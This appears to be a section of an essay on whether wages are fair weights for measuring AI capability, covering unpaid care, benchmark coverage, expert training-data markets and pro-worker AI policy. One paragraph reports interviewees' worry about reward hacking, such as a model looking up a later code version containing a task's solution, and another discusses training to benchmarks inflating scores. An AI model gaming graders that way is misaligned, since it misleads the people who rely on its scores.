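Competition tends to push pay towards what a worker contributes, because a rival employer can profit by hiring someone who earns less than that. But this depends on workers being able to change employers easily. Suppose a nurse's work is worth $50 an hour to the only hospital in her area. The hospital may be able to pay her $35, because she would have to move house to get a better offer. If capabilities were weighted by wages, an AI system that could do her job would get 30% less credit than the work is worth. Value added would include the missing $15 as the hospital's surplus. Workers can also have strong bargaining power, as when a union wins pay above what its members would earn in a competitive market.

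Licensing limits can raise pay too. If a state halved the number of new dentists it licensed, dentists' fees would probably rise, and each filling would count for more in a wage-weighted score even though it was no harder to do. If employers discriminate by paying one group less for equally good work, the occupations where that group is common get too little weight.

Governments often set public-sector pay by grade and years of service, so a physics teacher and a history teacher may earn the same even if schools can't find enough physics teachers. If a government froze teachers' pay while everyone else's rose by 20%, teachers' share of the wage bill would fall by about a sixth, with no change in what pupils learned. Weighting by value added instead of wages wouldn't correct this, because statisticians value state schooling mostly by its cost, much of which is teachers' pay.

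Canada's household statistics show how much unequal pay can affect a weight. Statistics Canada's *Women's share of unpaid household work, 2015 and 2019* reports that women did 60.1% of the hours in 2019 but only 56.9% of the work as valued by forgone wages. These figures imply an average value of C$25.78 for an hour of a woman's housework and C$29.41 for an hour of a man's. The method gives a meal a lower value when a woman cooks it, even if it feeds as many people, because women earn less in their paid jobs.

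Replacement cost removes part of this difference because it uses the same wage whoever does the task. Women's share of the value rises to 58.7%, which is still below their share of the hours. The rest of the gap comes from the mix of tasks. *Measuring the value of women's contribution to the Canadian economy* (2023) points out that women do more of the caregiving, which the market pays less for than jobs that men mostly do, such as repairs.

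Suppose an AI system could take over 85% of the unpaid work that women do, however one measures it, and none of the work that men do:

| How unpaid work is weighted | Women's share | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| Replacement cost | 58.7% | 49.9% |
| Forgone wage | 56.9% | 48.4% |

The system does "most" of the work only if every hour counts equally. But the differences are small and would matter only near a threshold. They also don't measure discrimination alone, because men's and women's wages also differ for other reasons, including occupation and experience.

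### Whose work should count?

Better pay data wouldn't answer the more basic ethical objection that prices depend on what people can afford as well as on what they need, so the wishes of the rich count for more. Prices also reflect past decisions about which work deserved good pay. A hospice worker's skill at calming dying patients gets a low weight because hospices pay badly, and a daughter's skill at calming her dying mother gets none because she is unpaid. Using these weights to define general intelligence implies that such work takes little intelligence, or at least that a machine could lack the ability without losing much generality.

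Defenders of economic weights can reply that every alternative also requires a judgement about what matters. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten mental abilities 10% each, which treats hearing as equal to reasoning and leaves out physical care. Wages at least reflect the choices of millions of employers, workers and customers, while a few researchers can choose cognitive weights. Defenders can add that the judgement is less visible in alternatives such as equal weights, which look neutral and so attract little argument.

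The first part of this reply is right, so the objection doesn't justify preferring just any other set of weights. The claim about visibility is much weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues state their weights in a sentence, and anyone who thinks reasoning deserves 20% can say so. A wage is also easy to look up, but the judgements behind it are scattered across decades of pay deals, licensing rules and prejudice. A reader could easily mistake childcare's 0.17% share of wages for a neutral fact about childcare.

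### Could other measures of value give better weights?

Satellite accounts are national statistics that supplement GDP by covering what it leaves out. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has published one for household production for nearly 30 years. Countries are likely to produce more of them, because the international rules for national accounts that the UN adopted in 2025 give unpaid work more attention. *Measuring well-being*, a draft UN chapter, calls the exclusion of unpaid work a "significant limitation" of GDP as a measure of well-being. It proposes accounts in hours as well as in money, because money values alone are unlikely to reflect everything that unpaid work contributes.

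Accounts of household work are the most practical of the available corrections. The data already exist, and Bridgman matches each household service with the industry that sells something similar, such as home cooking with restaurants. Tests of how well a robot does paid kitchen work could therefore provide some evidence about unpaid cooking too. But accounts in money use market wages, so if childcare workers are underpaid, parents' work is undervalued too. Accounts in hours avoid this problem but treat all hours as equally valuable. Someone would also have to define what it means to outperform a parent, which is much harder than defining it for a cook.

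GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, also counts consumer surplus. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) proposed supplementing national accounts with cheap surveys of the kind later used for AI. Collis calculates that counting the benefits of Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2004 and 2017.

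GDP-B is useful for tracking how much people gain from new products, but it would be hard to turn into weights for work. It values products, and there is no obvious way to divide Facebook's value between the programmers who run it and the friends who post photographs. The values of similar products also can't simply be added together. Someone might give up ChatGPT for almost nothing if they could switch to Gemini, but want hundreds of dollars to give up both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about all AI tools at once. But asking about whole categories creates a problem for essentials. Many people would refuse any sum to go a year without doctors, and if one domain has no finite value, nobody can calculate the others' shares.

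A more direct approach would be to ask a representative sample of people to divide 100 points among different kinds of work. A cleaner's answer would count as much as a billionaire's, and the list could include unpaid care. But people know little about jobs they never see, so the engineers who keep the power grid stable might get few points until there was a blackout. The result would also depend on how the list grouped work. Care would probably get more points in total if childcare, nursing and care of the elderly were separate entries than if they were combined.

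Such a survey would be more useful as a check on wage weights than as a replacement for them. If people gave childcare ten points out of 100, for example, its weight would be about 60 times its share of wages. Some of that gap would come from unpaid childcare, which BEA's figures could help measure, and the rest from low pay or respondents' misjudgements.

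## Do commercial incentives steer AI towards high-wage work?

Wages may influence which work AI learns to do, even if they measure the value of that work poorly. Developers can charge more for AI that replaces or assists highly paid workers. If developers respond to this incentive, AI will improve fastest in the domains with the largest economic weights, and its wage-weighted scores will rise faster than scores that count every domain equally.

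### Hourly pay, market size and cost

Economists have studied how wages affect new technology since at least the 1960s. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identified two opposing forces. The price effect encourages innovation for scarce, expensive kinds of labour or equipment, while the market size effect favours abundant ones, because more people can use the result. Which force is stronger depends on how easily one kind can replace another. The theory covers technology in general, so it needs some adaptation to apply to AI that replaces workers.

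Suppose AI could take over a tenth of the hours in two occupations, where everyone works 2,000 hours a year:

| | Claims clerks | Tax lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $150 |
| Wage bill | $40bn | $30bn |
| Employers' yearly saving if AI costs $10 per hour replaced | $2.0bn | $2.8bn |
| Employers' yearly saving if AI costs $1 per hour replaced | $3.8bn | $3.0bn |

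At $10 an hour, AI saves more on the lawyers despite their smaller wage bill, because it costs half as much as a clerk but only a fifteenth as much as a lawyer. At $1 an hour, it saves more on the clerks. As AI's running cost approaches zero, the savings approach a tenth of each wage bill, so cheap AI should make developers care less about an occupation's hourly pay and more about its total wage bill.

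Development costs can reverse the order again. If the legal system cost $2 billion to develop and the clerical one $0.5 billion, then even at $10 an hour the clerks would offer the larger gain in the first year, $1.5 billion compared with $0.8 billion. (The savings are the most a developer could charge. Competition would probably push the price lower.)

### Which work do benchmarks cover?

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares AI benchmarks with the American labour market. It covers 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. An AI model matched a sample of these tasks with O\*NET's 1,016 occupations. Most of the benchmarking effort went to computing and mathematics, which the paper puts at 7.6% of employment.

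The true share may be even smaller, since Wan and colleagues cite a count that gave 3.5%. Wang and colleagues may have counted some workers more than once, because O\*NET splits some computing occupations into several entries.

Other well-paid office work received little attention. This table combines their figures with a count from Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*:

| Field | Digital share of work | Share of benchmark tasks | Occupations covered in Mercor's count |
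|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |

Mercor counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more benchmark prompts. A few dozen prompts are enough to cover most legal occupations, so law can look well covered in one column and neglected in the other. Computing also leads in Mercor's count, with 29 of 36 occupations covered.

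Wages don't seem to determine what researchers test, since Wang and colleagues found little coverage of either management, which is well paid, or personal care, which is badly paid. They conclude that researchers choose tasks mainly for "methodological convenience", meaning that the instructions are easy to write and the answers easy to check. This is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of coverage and don't test it.

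These results are weaker evidence about commercial incentives, because many of the benchmarks were written by university researchers, who earn nothing when a company replaces a manager. Developers' spending is a better guide to what they want.

### Paying professionals to train AI

*OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes Mercury, an OpenAI project aimed at replacing the entry-level work of junior bankers. In October 2025, the project was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for deals such as stock market listings. Each was expected to submit about one model a week, formatted to industry norms down to the margins and italicised percentages. They corrected any mistakes a reviewer found before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

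Similar offers have since become common, at higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers. Surge AI, another supplier of training data, offered management consultants and investment bankers $300 to $500, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*

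Mercor has advertised $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers and $110 to $250 for doctors, but the average for all AI trainers is only $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. The AI training business is still large. Mercor pays its experts over $4 million a day, and a competitor, Handshake, earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training before paying its contractors, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

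A high hourly rate doesn't by itself show that developers are targeting high-wage work. A lawyer with paying clients won't write test questions for $31 an hour, so the rate partly reflects what she could earn elsewhere. Her higher pay should push developers towards cheaper occupations, so their willingness to pay it suggests that they expect legal ability to be worth a lot. A proper comparison of occupations would need the total spent on each, which can't be worked out from advertised rates.

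Hiring more expensive experts also adds only modestly to the total cost of a training task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. They also cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task. If a task took five hours to write, a lawyer at $400 an hour would cost $2,000 and an engineer at $120 an hour would cost $600. With computing included, the legal task would cost $4,400 and the software task $3,000. The legal task would therefore cost less than 50% more, although the lawyer charges more than three times as much per hour.

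### Is the pull from wages or from easy checking?

Grading a model's attempts at a task can cost far more than writing the task. In reinforcement learning, the training method that uses most of these tasks, a model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. If a lawyer charging $400 an hour spent an hour on each of 64 attempts, grading one task would cost $25,600. Software tests can grade 64 attempts at a coding problem for almost nothing.

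Developers can avoid most of the cost of having a lawyer mark every attempt by hiring the lawyer once to write marking criteria, which an AI model then applies. Much of the trade in professional tasks may therefore be an effort to make well-paid work checkable. This effort may not fully succeed, because the Center for AI Safety found that AI graders can be far too generous when marking freelance projects.

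Mathematics is the best case for separating the two explanations, because its answers are often easy to check but mathematicians earn a tiny share of American wages. If developers mainly followed wages, they would have had little reason to start with mathematics, yet Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that it and coding came first. Management has a large wage bill but few answers that anyone can check quickly, and it has received much less attention, at least in public benchmarks.

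Wages have had more influence on recent purchases than on earlier ones. One interviewee thought that mathematics might be shrinking as a source of training tasks, and another said that training on it helps less with other abilities. Demand is growing for enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One founder, who sells training environments, said that developers focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that this work is both. That is partly a sales pitch, but it fits the order in which the fields developed. Wages seem to matter mostly when developers choose among kinds of work they know how to check.

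AI developers' focus on software doesn't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict it. Software has a large wage bill and many automatic tests, programmers have published huge amounts of code, and AI developers can use coding ability in their own research. That last reason would make it worth training AI on software even if no customer paid for it.

Data may also have a separate effect. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which using AI for a task produces data that make AI better at it, so firms use AI for more of the task and produce still more data. Some data also improve AI at related tasks. In one version of the model, firms quickly automate a small core of tasks that share data, while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Computing today looks a lot like that core, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't show that data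 caused computing's lead.

Usage by occupation doesn't settle the question either, because people use AI for what it already does well. Computer programmers ranked first in Anthropic's usage data, which fits the hypothesis that commercial incentives steer AI towards high-wage work, but the ranking may only reflect earlier decisions about training. AI companies' revenue may reflect those decisions too. A company that trained its models mainly on code would sell mostly to programmers, even if lawyers would have been a better market.

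One could test this by tracking what developers spend on training tasks after work becomes easier to check in several fields at once. Suppose better AI graders made legal memos and school lesson plans equally easy to mark. If developers then spent much more on the memos, relative to each field's size, the most likely reason would be the higher pay in law.

### What happens when a priced benchmark becomes a target?

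A benchmark weighted by economic value can also influence what developers train on. Suppose a system scores 30% on a benchmark that represents occupations with a $3 trillion wage bill, about the size of GDPval's. Its developer then trains it on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's. Its score rises to 80%, but it would score only 40% on new tasks from the same occupations. Multiplying the wage bill by the benchmark score would credit the system with $2.4 trillion of work, whereas using the score on new tasks would give $1.2 trillion.

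Pricing benchmark tasks can worsen a bias towards high-wage work by showing developers which tasks matter most to the score. On a benchmark scored in dollars earned, one $10,000 project counts as much as a hundred $100 projects. A developer that wants a better score has good reason to train for work like the expensive project, even if the cheap ones cover a much wider range of skills.

Training for a test is a problem when the test leaves out part of the job. If a test fairly sampled everything lawyers do, a system that learned to pass it would have learned to do legal work. But GDPval and APEX-Agents both leave out dealing with clients, so training could raise scores on both without any improvement in that part of the job.

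Developers have plenty of opportunity to train for benchmarks. Barber and Denain say that the same environment can be used for training or testing, and that Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments, some based on prominent benchmarks. Mercor, which makes APEX-Agents, also sells training data in the professions it tests, according to Sacra's *Mercor turns hiring engine into benchmarking*. Interviewees also worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high mark without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that contains the solution. But they were discussing graders used in training rather than benchmarks. None of this shows that the score on a priced benchmark has risen faster than ability in the work it represents.

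Evaluators could check whether gains on the public tasks carry over to the wider work by writing new tasks for the same occupations, at the same prices and difficulty, and keeping them secret. If a new model improved by 30 points on the public tasks but only 10 on the secret ones, most of its gain would not carry over. For GDPval, evaluators could use the 1,100 tasks that OpenAI has not made public, alongside the 220 that it has. But OpenAI wrote the benchmark, so an outside body would need to run the test on OpenAI's own models.

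### Should governments change the direction?

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* that researchers, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to build AI that imitates people. Workers lose bargaining power, and with it their share of what the economy produces, when machines can replace them, but if machines help them do new things, they remain necessary and can ask for a share of the gains. He also thought that imitating people is too modest a goal. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery and free time, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. A definition of AGI based on existing work encourages developers to aim for machines that imitate people in this way.

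In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a similar case and quote OpenAI's definition as an example of the goal they want to move away from. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. For example, one AI tool for aircraft maintenance might let "any kid with a screwdriver" follow instructions, while another might help experienced technicians diagnose unusual faults. Both could save an airline money, but only the second would make the technicians' expertise more valuable.

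Markets can direct automation to the wrong work when workers earn rents, the part of their pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour but could earn only $25 in another job, and a machine can replace her for $30 an hour. Her employer saves $10 an hour by using the machine, but the economy spends $30 to free up labour worth $25, a loss of $5 an hour. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target work with high rents for automation. If so, high wages can attract AI to work where automation adds little or even does harm.

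They have less evidence about AI developers. They admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how much investment goes to automation, and they rely on anecdotes. They also blame the AI field's devotion to AGI, but this is hard to separate from the profit motive, since a company might pursue AGI to make money.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine policy directions. For instance, governments could use their large share of health and education spending to buy tools that support nurses and teachers, or fund research into how people and AI can work together. They could also tax labour and software more equally, since the US tax code currently favours firms that automate over firms that hire.

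Gans objects that nobody can reliably tell which technologies are pro-worker. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that lets more people do expert work can lower the pay of existing experts. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore think such tools have mixed effects on workers. Gans replies that education does the same thing, yet hardly anyone considers universal schooling bad for workers. He thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and that most of the nine proposals have no clear connection to such a failure.

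There is also a case for letting the market choose. High wages often mean that customers want more of a service than the available workers can supply. If legal advice is expensive, AI that makes it cheaper could help many people who now go without a lawyer. Companies also learn quickly when a product doesn't sell, whereas a government programme can continue for years after it has failed. If governments chose instead, professions would lobby to protect their own work, much as they already use licensing rules to keep out competitors.

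This case is strongest where pay reflects scarcity and weakest where it reflects rents or taxes. Data may be another exception. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, firms ignore the benefit that their data will bring to others, which is the kind of unpriced effect Gans asks for. But the right correction depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If tasks depend strongly on each other, a planner would use more AI where data are scarce, because those tasks hold back the rest. If tasks can easily replace each other, the planner would concentrate AI on tasks that already have plenty of data.

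Taxing labour and software equally is the easiest of these proposals to defend, because it doesn't require officials to predict which inventions will help workers. Subsidies for pro-worker AI do, so governments should start with small trials that measure the effects on both workers' pay and the quality of the service. For example, a hospital could give an AI diagnostic assistant to some of its nurse practitioners, then compare their later earnings and their patients' health with those of nurse practitioners who didn't have it.
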